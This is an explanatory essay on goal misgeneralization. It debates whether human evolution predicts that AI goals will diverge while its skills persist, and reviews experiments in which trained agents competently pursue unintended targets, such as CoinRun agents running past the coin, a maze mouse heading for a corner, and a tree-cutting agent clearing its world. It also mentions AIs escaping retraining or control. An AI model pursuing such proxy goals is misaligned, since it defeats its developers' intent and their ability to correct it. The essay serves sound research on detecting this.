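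To avoid confusion about what evolution "wants", Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a minor deity called Ev designs people 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Ev gives them a way to learn and some innate drives, including hunger and an aversion to pain, then tests the design in Africa and leaves. When Ev returns in 2025, people are taking hormonal birth control, using drugs to suppress the appetite Ev gave them, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games.

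Ev might be pleased that there are eight billion people, or appalled that so many of them avoid having more children, depending on what exactly Ev wanted. We can't tell that from the original design. If people later replaced their DNA with some other molecule, Ev might consider this a triumph or a catastrophe. Either way, Ev would be surprised, and Byrnes thinks the programmers of a very capable AI could be surprised in the same way. But they could watch their AI much more closely than Ev watched people.

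### Genes don't train behavior directly

Quintin Pope objects that natural selection and AI training work very differently. Selection changes genes, which affect how a brain develops and how it learns from a lifetime of experience. It never directly corrects a particular thought or habit, whereas gradient descent adjusts the very network that produces the behavior.

A trained robot also stays the same when it enters a new building, whereas a child who grows up in a modern city has learned from modern experience since birth. Pope considers the child's upbringing a new training run, with starting equipment similar to an ancient hunter-gatherer's. The behavior of modern adults is therefore poor evidence about how a finished AI would behave in a new situation.

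In *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope applies this to ice cream. Nobody ate ice cream in the ancestral environment, so selection couldn't act against a taste for it. AI developers, however, can penalize a model for behavior they don't want. This difference is a strong reason not to predict AI behavior from human history, though it doesn't apply if an AI invents its own equivalent of ice cream after its developers can no longer retrain it.

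*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a closer comparison to AI training. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and control their surroundings, much as developers choose an AI's rewards and training data. After thousands of years alongside people, dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces. Most modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and the main exceptions were bred for aggression.

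According to the essay, this might not be enough, because a superintelligent dog that loved having good owners might build better ones and neglect or replace humanity. Breeders would have time to correct this if they raised the dogs' intelligence gradually and checked their behavior along the way. Dogs are evidence that deliberate selection can produce friendliness that lasts for generations, which makes them a good test of whether training can instill a goal. But they haven't gained the ability to invent new ways of satisfying their drives, so they are weak evidence on whether the goal would survive a large increase in skill.

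Another difference is that human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could make them desire, whereas a language model can already describe what its developers want. This difference is less important than it seems, because people could understand the idea of having many grandchildren long before they knew about genes. Selection could have made that everyone's strongest desire, which would have matched fitness much more closely than a desire for comfort or status. It did not, so having a suitable concept was evidently not enough.

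### Culture and the leap in skill

Pope also objects to the third premise. Human brains changed very little as people went from stone tools to spacecraft, but each generation became able to pass on more of what it had learned. Most of what an ancient animal learned was lost when it died, while people could teach their children, who built on that knowledge with discoveries of their own.

Pope roughly calculates that a brain making two learning updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned survived them, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. People gained so much so quickly because they found a way to pass on learning that would otherwise have died with them. AI developers don't discard everything a model has learned after each small update,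 so Pope doesn't expect a similar leap in AI.

This is mainly an argument against a sudden jump, which the asymmetry claim doesn't require. Defenders of the analogy also dispute the argument itself. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* argues that AIs could use the same mechanisms that Pope credits for the human leap. Byrnes thinks Pope focuses too much on passing ideas along and too little on picking out the good ones and building on them.

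Culture complicates the claim about goals as well. People learn from their society how many children to have and what else to want, so birth rates have fallen partly because desires changed, not only because of new technology. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the abolition of slavery, much of which they attribute to the Christian belief that all people have equal standing before God. They think the role of culture is another reason to worry, because a different kind of mind would respond differently to the same arguments and history.

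A critic could argue from the same evidence that if culture can change people's goals this much, training throughout an AI's life might keep its goals close to what people want. But the human case shows only that later learning can redirect goals, not which way it would redirect an AI's. People's later learning came from other people, most of whom weren't trying to maximize anyone's genetic fitness. An AI's later learning might come from its developers, from other AIs or from its own successes.

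### Selection for wanting children

Natural selection is still acting on humans. If some people want children more than others, and part of the difference is genetic, then genes that strengthen the desire should become more common now that contraception makes having children depend more on wanting them. Several people raised this objection to Cannell's essay. On this view, low birth rates are a temporary mismatch that selection will correct.

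It would take a long time. Suppose that carriers of some genetic variant have 10 percent more surviving children than everyone else. If 1 percent of people carry it now, and children simply inherit it from one parent, the number of generations before half of them do is

ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48

or about 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. A stronger effect would work faster, but contraception spread across the world in a few decades, and laws, housing costs and beliefs about family size can change within one lifetime. Technology may also change reproduction again before selection has caught up with the last change.

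The correction also changes a population without changing the people in it. A woman who doesn't want children usually doesn't start wanting them because other people's genes are spreading faster than hers. The closest counterpart in AI would be developers deleting the models they notice pursuing the wrong goal and making more copies of the rest. This could work well as long as the developers keep control and the models change slowly enough. It would put no pressure on a single AI that had already escaped their control.

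Selection for people who want children might not restore fitness as a goal either. It would strengthen a desire that currently correlates with fitness, but the parents in Soares's example would still love a child without a genome.

### What one case can show

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about whether evolution is a good guide to AI, the pessimist says he keeps returning to human evolution because it is "our only example" of an outer optimization process that produced a general intelligence. A single example is worth studying closely, but it is a poor basis for estimating a probability.

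Suppose that a fraction r of all processes that create a general intelligence produce one whose skills outlast its pursuit of whatever the process selected for. Someone who knows nothing about r might begin by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If they then observe only human evolution, and count it as one such case, the probability that r is less than x becomes x². That leaves a 25 percent chance that r is below one half, and the middle 95 percent of the probability runs from about 0.16 to 0.99. A different starting assumption would give different numbers. The calculation also treats human evolution as a random draw from a group that includes AI training, and Pope's objections are reasons to doubt that.

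Sotala distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from the case. The first is that a behavior that served a purpose when it developed may not serve it in new conditions. Sotala agrees, and contraception is a clear example. The second is that an AI's behavior will by default depart catastrophically from its intended goal. Human history doesn't establish this, since most people still want children and put great effort into raising them.

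Other species don't supply the missing cases, because none of them developed comparably general skills. An animal in unfamiliar conditions often just does badly, which is closer to losing its skills than to using them to pursue something else. Someone who counted every species equally might therefore conclude that skills usually fail first, while a defender of the threshold reading would say that only humans crossed the threshold. Biologists can't settle the matter by rerunning human evolution with a different climate or an earlier invention of contraception, but AI researchers can retrain a simple agent repeatedly, changing one feature of its environment each time.

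## How to tell a wrong goal from lost competence

Retraining simple agents can test the asymmetry claim only if researchers can tell a wrong goal from lost competence. The agent that learned to visit colored spheres in order is a useful case because it failed in both ways.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that DeepMind researchers had trained for an earlier project on learning by imitation and hadn't designed to go wrong. The agent moved around a simulated world 32 meters square, with obstacles and five spheres. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting an incorrect one. An expert bot often led the way and then disappeared partway through, so the agent had to remember the order. It got no reward for staying near the bot, but following the bot was an excellent way to find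 out where to go.

When its view was flipped, the agent just got stuck. When it was paired with an "anti-expert", a bot that always went to an incorrect sphere next, it followed the bot into one penalty after another. Its average score over 100 runs with this bot was negative, far worse than random. Shah and colleagues note that an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1. They had hoped the agent would follow the bot until the first penalty and then explore for itself.

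A score far below random is good evidence of a wrong goal, because it is hard to visit the wrong spheres so reliably without skill. But this test works only if reaching the wrong target loses points. A delivery robot that leaves a parcel at a stranger's door earns 0, and so does one that gets stuck in the stairwell. To tell those two apart, we have to look at the robot's path as well as its score.

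### Agents and fixed rules

Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether a system's path is better explained by treating it as an *agent*, which chooses moves that lead to some rewarded outcome, or as a *device*, which follows a fixed rule for what to do given what it senses.

The distinction between agents and devices comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which formalizes an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone counts as a device because it is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. AlphaGo's policy network only reacts to the board and can play Go well without looking ahead. Still, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of all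 its internal numbers, so a system can count as an agent in this sense without planning.

Let τ be the path that the system took, R a possible reward and d a possible fixed rule. The test calculates

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × w(R), summed over all the rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × w(d), summed over all the rules d

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would take path τ, and w(R) is R's weight before anyone sees the path. The weights add up to 1. The second formula works the same way. Langosco and colleagues diagnose goal misgeneralization if the system earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agent is larger than p_device for its paths.

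They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible reward was for reaching one particular square, and all were weighted equally. The imagined agent took a shortest route to its square except for random slips, and the calculation averaged over every possible rate of slipping. The imagined device chose a direction based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, also with slips.

The researchers generated the paths themselves, without a trained network, so that they knew the right answers. To imitate a wrong goal, they had the system go straight to where the goal used to be. To imitate a breakdown, they supposed that it had memorized a single route and then started somewhere else. It moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the memorized route, which it then followed. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so smaller numbers mean a better explanation.

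| Path | Agent: −ln p | Device: −ln p | Published probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

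probability of an agent = p_agent ÷ (p_agent + p_device)

For the wrong goal, the gap is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the path is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent explanation. For the breakdown, the gap is 72 − 69 = 3 in the other direction, and the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + e³), or about 0.047. The published figure is 0.0674, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.6. The difference is probably due to rounding in the 72 and the 69.

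The breakdown verdict is much weaker than the wrong-goal verdict. Someone who was 95 percent sure beforehand that the system was an agent would still put the probability at about 58 percent after seeing the wandering path. The two scores are more informative than the gap between them, because neither is noticeably better than chance. The scores are negative log probabilities, so lower is better, and choosing among four moves at random would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3, over 50 moves. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, with 141.64 for the device explanation and 144.11 for the agent explanation, compared with 138.6 for chance. When their system ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored 18.01, far better than the 34.7 for chance. "Device" can therefore mean either a simple reflex or no pattern at all, so a tester should include pure chance as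 a third explanation.

### Could the system do what was intended?

Shah and colleagues use a different test, which applies to any learning system. The system's behavior in the new setting must fit some goal other than the intended one. The test adds a requirement that the system be capable of the intended task there. They count it as capable if somebody could tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could teach the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a model's instructions or training it on a few more examples.

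Their simplest example is an assistant that books flights for a woman named Alice. It learns three numbers, which represent how much she cares about cost, stops and flying at night. Alice likes cheap daytime flights, but the assistant learns numbers that fit her past choices equally well and make it choose expensive night flights. Anyone who could edit the three numbers could make it choose as Alice would, so it is capable of booking the right flights and its failure is goal misgeneralization. But it isn't capable of picking the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its three numbers represents that.

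The two tests could give different results for the delivery robot. Suppose that in a new building the recipient lives behind a green door at the top of a spiral staircase, which the robot can't climb, and a stranger lives behind a blue door on the ground floor. The robot goes straight to the blue door. Its path is consistent with pursuing blue doors, and it gets no reward, so it meets Langosco and colleagues' definition. But if teaching it to climb spiral stairs would take months, it doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition, and they would call this a capability failure.

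Shah and colleagues' verdict is more useful to the engineers, because they learn from it that correcting the target won't be enough. The other verdict is more relevant to the asymmetry claim, because steering competence is skill at reaching whatever outcome the behavior is directed at, and this robot reached it. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and it doesn't specify how much tuning counts as quick.

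Testing the robot in a single building also isn't enough, because Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization over a set of new situations, in which the system must be robustly capable of pursuing the other goal. If some buildings in the set have their blue door at the top of a spiral staircase that the robot can't climb, it doesn't meet that definition. Whether the robot counts as competent at seeking blue doors therefore depends on which buildings the tester includes.

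Some failures are hard to classify on any definition. One program for spotting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Shah and colleagues list this as a wrong goal, detecting rulers. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, points out that such a system will also fail to predict cancer on more varied photographs, which is a loss of capability. Hadshar adds that people could observe only the systems' behavior in examples like this, so they couldn't know what goal, if any, the systems had learned. A tester could still show the program harmless moles photographed beside rulers and tumors photographed without them. "Detects rulers" would be a good description if the program called nearly all the moles malignant and nearly all the tumors harmless, but a poor one if its answers were scattered.

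Choosing a target can itself take skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about agents that propose targets to themselves and evaluate them before acting. To evaluate a target, the agent has to estimate whether and how it could get there. If it wrongly believes that it can reach an impossible target, that mistake is both a failure of skill and a reason for it to pursue the wrong thing. Similarly, a delivery robot that misreads an ornate nameplate will cross the building without trouble and leave the parcel with the wrong person. Its path looks exactly like that of a robot with a wrong target. The engineers could find out that its reading is at fault only by changing the lettering and the door colors separately.

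### Fitting a target after the fact

The biggest difficulty is that anyone who has seen a system's behavior can nearly always find a goal that fits it. For example, the agent that got stuck near the top of the map could be described as competently pursuing the goal of staying there. If testers may describe it that way, every breakdown becomes the competent pursuit of a strange goal, and no experiment could count against the asymmetry claim. A skeptic could do the reverse and say that the agent that followed the anti-expert was pursuing the correct order but was very bad at it. Every wrong goal then becomes a breakdown, and no experiment could count in the claim's favor.

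Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They were asking whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. They divide a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy. If π is the policy that someone observes, an explanation is any pair for which

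p(R) = π

For any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. One of the simplest explanations pairs a planner that takes the biggest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both the planner and the reward also makes an explanation hardly any more complicated. A robot that skillfully seeks blue doors behaves exactly like one that has the goal of avoiding blue doors and always chooses the worst action for that goal. To rule out such explanations, people have to assume something about what sensible planning looks like, and they can't get that assumption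 from behavior alone.

Langosco and colleagues' test includes such an assumption, since its imagined agent always takes a best move apart from random slips. This excludes the robot that hates blue doors, but the verdict can still depend on which agents and targets the tester allows. Orseau and colleagues show this with a path that heads for one colored balloon and then turns toward another. Lower scores mean a better fit, and the path scores 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a single fixed goal. Allowing the agent to change its goal occasionally lowers its score to 30.3, which changes the verdict from device to agent. In another of their examples, a system that turns whenever it meets a wall is classed as a device, scoring 20.09 as a device and 45.55 as an agent. The only goals on the list were four balloons, so the test did not include "avoid walls" as a possible goal.

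*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from problems like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that such tests show only how well a formal model fits a system. This weakens the asymmetry claim less than it weakens claims about what a machine really wants, because a target here is only the outcome that behavior is directed at. Two people can calculate which model fits better, provided they agree on the models before they see the results.

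### Limits on invented targets

One safeguard is to penalize complexity, which Langosco and colleagues' formula does by weighting each candidate goal. With about 400 possible squares, each gets a weight of about 1/400, which adds a penalty of at most ln 400, or about 6, to the agent's score. On the wrong-goal path, the agent explanation still had an advantage of 15.9 after this penalty. The tester could add useless candidates until the list was about 8 million times as long before the device explanation scored equally well.

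An invented target loses its advantage under the same rule. There are 4⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 moves on the grid. Suppose a tester allows a separate target for each sequence, such as "go up, up, left, down...". For any random walk, one of these targets will fit perfectly. But if all the targets have equal weight, each has a weight of 1/4⁵⁰, which adds 50 × ln 4, or 69.3 again, to its score. The perfect fit therefore scores no better than rolling the die.

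It also helps to define targets by outcomes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that every policy maximizes some reward tailored to it, so any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid this trivial result. Their measure lets the tester define goals over the state of the world and leave out the system's own actions. The tester could then use "the parcel is at a blue door" as a target, but not "the wheels turn in this exact sequence".

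"Be near the top of the map" is also a simple outcome, so these two rules don't exclude it. To test this description, the researchers could start the agent in different places, or build a wall between the agent and the top. If the agent went around the wall, the description would have predicted something new. If it pressed against the wall, "keeps moving up" would be a better description. Langosco and colleagues used this method in the video game CoinRun. They let their agent pass through the wall at the end of the level to find out whether it was heading for the wall or just to the right.

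Persistence alone isn't enough to show that a system is pursuing a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one possible measure of persistence, which is how many times a model will remeasure an object's height before giving its best estimate, even though each new measurement helps less than the last. But a language model stuck in a loop, giving the same output over and over, can also look determined. Consistent failure isn't enough either. A wrong goal should make a system fail in the same direction each time (bias, in statistics), while confusion should scatter its failures (variance). But a mechanical fault can also cause consistent failure, and a robot with a faulty wheel may jam in the same corner every day.

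The strictest procedure would be to watch the system in half of the new environments, write down the target that seems to explain its behavior, and use that target to predict what it will do in the other half. If the tester has to revise the target after each environment, they haven't found one that explains the system's behavior.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare how far skills and goals generalize, researchers need to measure both on the same scale. Shah and colleagues used a suitable one in a different experiment, to measure how eagerly an agent chopped down trees. Applied to any target, it would be

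(the system's score − a random policy's score) ÷ (a very good policy's score − the random policy's score)

so 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as the very good policy. The tester would calculate it for the intended target and for each rival on the list. With the anti-expert, the sphere agent's result would be below 0 for the correct order and presumably close to 1 for staying with its partner.

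The tests for competence and for keeping the intended goal also have to be equally strict. If a robot counts as competent whenever it avoids getting stuck, but counts as keeping its goal only if every parcel reaches the right person, competence will seem to generalize further just because its test is easier to pass. A long list of rival goals has a similar effect, because the system can show competence by doing well on any of them but can keep the intended goal in only one way. The complexity penalty partly corrects for this.

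The changes also need to be a fair sample, so researchers can't use environments designed to produce goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues suggest varying the features that stayed fixed during training and counting what fraction lead to a wrong goal. Such features are easy to overlook. For instance, a scheduling assistant trained before 2020 would never have encountered a pandemic, and might keep booking restaurants for someone who now wanted video calls. Researchers should also train each system several times, since chance partly determines which goal it learns.

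It is harder to count the cases where a system still pursues the intended goal but can no longer reach it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that methods for inferring goals from behavior go wrong on repeated mistakes if they expect only random ones. A robot that keeps driving into the bottom of a staircase, trying to reach the right door at the top, might therefore seem to have no goal. Testers would then record a total breakdown, even though the robot still had the intended goal.

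Removing the obstacles that make a robot break down could change the result. Suppose engineers alter 100 fixed features of the robot's surroundings, one at a time. The robot delivers correctly in 70 cases, goes smoothly to a wrong door in 12, visibly tries for the right door but fails in 3, and breaks down in 15. Competence has survived in 82 cases and the intended target in 73, which favors the asymmetry claim by 9. The engineers then go back to the 15 breakdowns and remove whatever stopped the robot, for example by putting a ramp over the stairs. If it then heads for the right door in 10 of them, the intended target has survived in 83 cases, compared with 82 for competence, which favors the opposite claim by 1.

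The help must not point the robot toward either door. Retraining it to climb stairs would be riskier than building a ramp, because the new training might also change its target. Shah and colleagues' tuning test has the same problem if the tester uses it to find out which target a system already had.

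## Agents that competently pursued the wrong target

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

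An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To account for this, the researchers also tested their agent with an invisible coin. It missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so it hadn't learned to ignore the coin entirely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory, and found less sign that the coin mattered. Over ten training runs, with 1,000 test levels for each, their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Both results may be right for the agents concerned. All of the agents learned to run to the end, but perhaps only some ignored the coin.

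### Through the wall

Langosco and colleagues trained the policy alongside a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Training uses these estimates to identify the policy's moves that turned out better than expected. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference.

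They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. It went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. A policy that sought the situations the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The critic had learned to value being at the wall and the policy had learned to move right, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

CoinRun also tests Millidge's argument that a judge of outcomes generalizes further than a policy. The agent's critic, which judges outcomes by predicting the game's score, did no better than its policy after the same change. The test is limited because a critic learns from the agent's own experience, while a reward model learns from people's comparisons. But a reward model trained only on comparisons from the training levels would have had just as little evidence about whether the coin or the wall mattered.

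### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. In the test it could be anywhere, but the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In further training runs, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The mouse found the cheese more often in the test when this region was larger, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the habit lasted this long, because going to the corner was by then no longer a reliable way to find the cheese even in training.

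Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, so the mouse had to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so this well-known example of goal misgeneralization did what its trainers wanted in most of the mazes that could expose the problem.

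The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner depended on the maze. The researchers could predict it with 82.4 percent accuracy from the distance between the corner and the cheese and the distance between the fork and the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The straight-line distance from the fork still mattered after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracted the mouse more when it looked close. The mouse's target is better described as "go to the cheese if it looks close, and otherwise to the corner" than as either half alone. This makes it hard to say simply that the mouse kept or lost the intended target.

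Mini and colleagues found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 *channels*, which are grids of numbers that the network computes from the image, had high values at the cheese's location. The researchers could often send the mouse to a place they chose, without retraining the network, by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. At least in this network, the same navigation skill could serve different targets.

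### A yellow gem and a red line

Agents could also mistake features other than location for the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the trainers wanted the agent to pursue lines or yellow things, and the training gave no evidence either way.

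Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate whether such agents favor color over shape. When the game shrank its images for the agent, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects to remove this difference and used small mazes, in which a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach a goal and random moves took 96.

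Most of their first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem. These agents differed only in their *random seed*, the number a computer uses to generate a network's starting values and, in this case, its training mazes.

The explanation seems to be how computers store color. An image file holds separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by either its red or its green part. To an agent that relies on green, a green line looks much like the goal. On plain black backgrounds, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second. The fit was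 looser than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected, so the way color is stored probably isn't the whole explanation.

They also found rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Engineers who tested only a few of these agents would probably have missed it. Results from one agent may therefore not apply to another, even if both were trained the same way.

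### Keys, shields and trees

A system can also pursue something that was only a means to the intended target. In an earlier version of the key-and-chest experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, but in the test it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

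The game displayed pictures of the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. Collecting extra keys is a clear case of competently pursuing the wrong goal, but chasing the pictures is closer to a breakdown because the agent could never reach them.

Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure without redesigning the environment for the test. Their agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid that began with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. The best policy was to collect shields until the monsters were gone, and then apples.

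The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of being without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, which put them in an unfamiliar situation, and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They did not ignore apples altogether, so their target was somewhere between the intended one and "always prefer shields". The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as random movement would.

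In Shah and colleagues' tree world, an agent earned 1 point for each tree it cut down, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. With n trees on the grid, and n between 1 and 9, the chance of a new tree at each step was

0.3 × ln(1 + n) ÷ ln 11

or about 29 percent with nine trees and 9 percent with one. With none, it was one in a million. The agent learned continuously, and the world never reset. At first it moved at random and cut few trees. As it became better at cutting, it cleared most of the 256 copies of the world that the researchers were running, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer. In other runs, where an empty grid could never regrow, the agent wiped out the trees for good.

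Shah and colleagues interpret the deforestation as pursuit of the wrong goal, cutting trees as fast as possible. It could also be a lack of skill, since an agent that doesn't foresee the result of cutting the last tree may fail to maximize its reward even if it is trying to. The agent's recovery fits this second interpretation, because feedback from the environment corrected the mistake, as we would expect for an error of skill if the feedback argument is right. This happened only in the runs where trees could grow back.

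### Training on one goal after another

Each of these agents learned a single task, but developers usually train today's most advanced AI systems in several stages with different aims. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how an agent's training history affects what it pursues later.

Their agents learned to reach objects in 8-by-8 mazes. Each object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which made 12 combinations. The researchers trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each use a single color channel, so blue would have given much the same results as red.

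For the test, the researchers added green and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent through 100 mazes with every pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Since the agents had trained with only one object in the maze, they had no reason to choose consistently between two. An agent might have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a rating for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of two objects, then

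probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so an object with a 200-point advantage should win about 76 percent of the time. They calculated the ratings from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions named the more popular object in 89.73 percent of cases, not counting near-ties. This figure also covers agents that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, which brought the total to 298.

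An agent that chooses consistently between objects may not be skilled at reaching them. Brown and Young also rated the outcome "reached neither" and set its rating at 0. The objects' average rating was below 0, so a typical agent was more likely to run out of time than to reach a typical object. It may have gotten lost or may not have been heading for either object. Agents that had trained on a wider variety of colors and shapes pursued more of the objects.

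The agents' choices depended on which features the network responded to most strongly. Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what the gem experiment seemed to show. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the color of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things.

Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of a different color still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent that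 had trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

### Predicting an agent's preferences

Brown and Young's method for predicting these effects, *latent policy gradients*, uses an agent's training history and doesn't look inside its network. It assigns a value to each color and shape and adds them up to get an object's value, v. If there is only one object in the maze, then

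probability of reaching it = e^v ÷ (1 + e^v)

The method simulates training by gradually adjusting the values in whatever direction most increases this probability for the current goal. A counterweight stops the increase when v reaches 1/τ. The researchers fitted τ to the data and got 0.698, so v stops at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 81 percent of the time.

To see the effects of training order in a simplified example, suppose all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, and an agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross.

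| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After the red diamond** | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| **After the red cross** | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The red cross already has a value of 0.72 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. It needs only another 0.72, which red and cross share equally, so the value for crosses ends up half what it would have been without the first stage. The value for diamonds doesn't change, because the agent meets no diamonds in the second stage. This is similar to the feedback argument, in which a target persists because it causes no errors that training could correct.

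In the full method, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. It uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler methods by measuring how far each method's predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Basis for the predictions | Average error |
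|---|---|
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| All stages, in order | 0.151 |
| Ratings fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last row shows the best result possible for any method based on consistent ratings, and the full method closes nearly four fifths of the gap between equal odds and that limit. It correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 87.7 percent of the clear-cut cases, or 79.0 percent when excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Those percentages are for data the researchers used to fit the method, but it did almost as well on training histories they had held back, with an error of 0.153. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error for agents with two stages was 0.185, about half the error from equal odds.

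Knowing the earlier stages helped prediction a lot. Their order had real effects, but knowing it hardly helped because those effects account for little of the overall variation. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, always with the same kind of network. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a different random seed can reverse a preference, some of what the method failed to predict may be due to chance.

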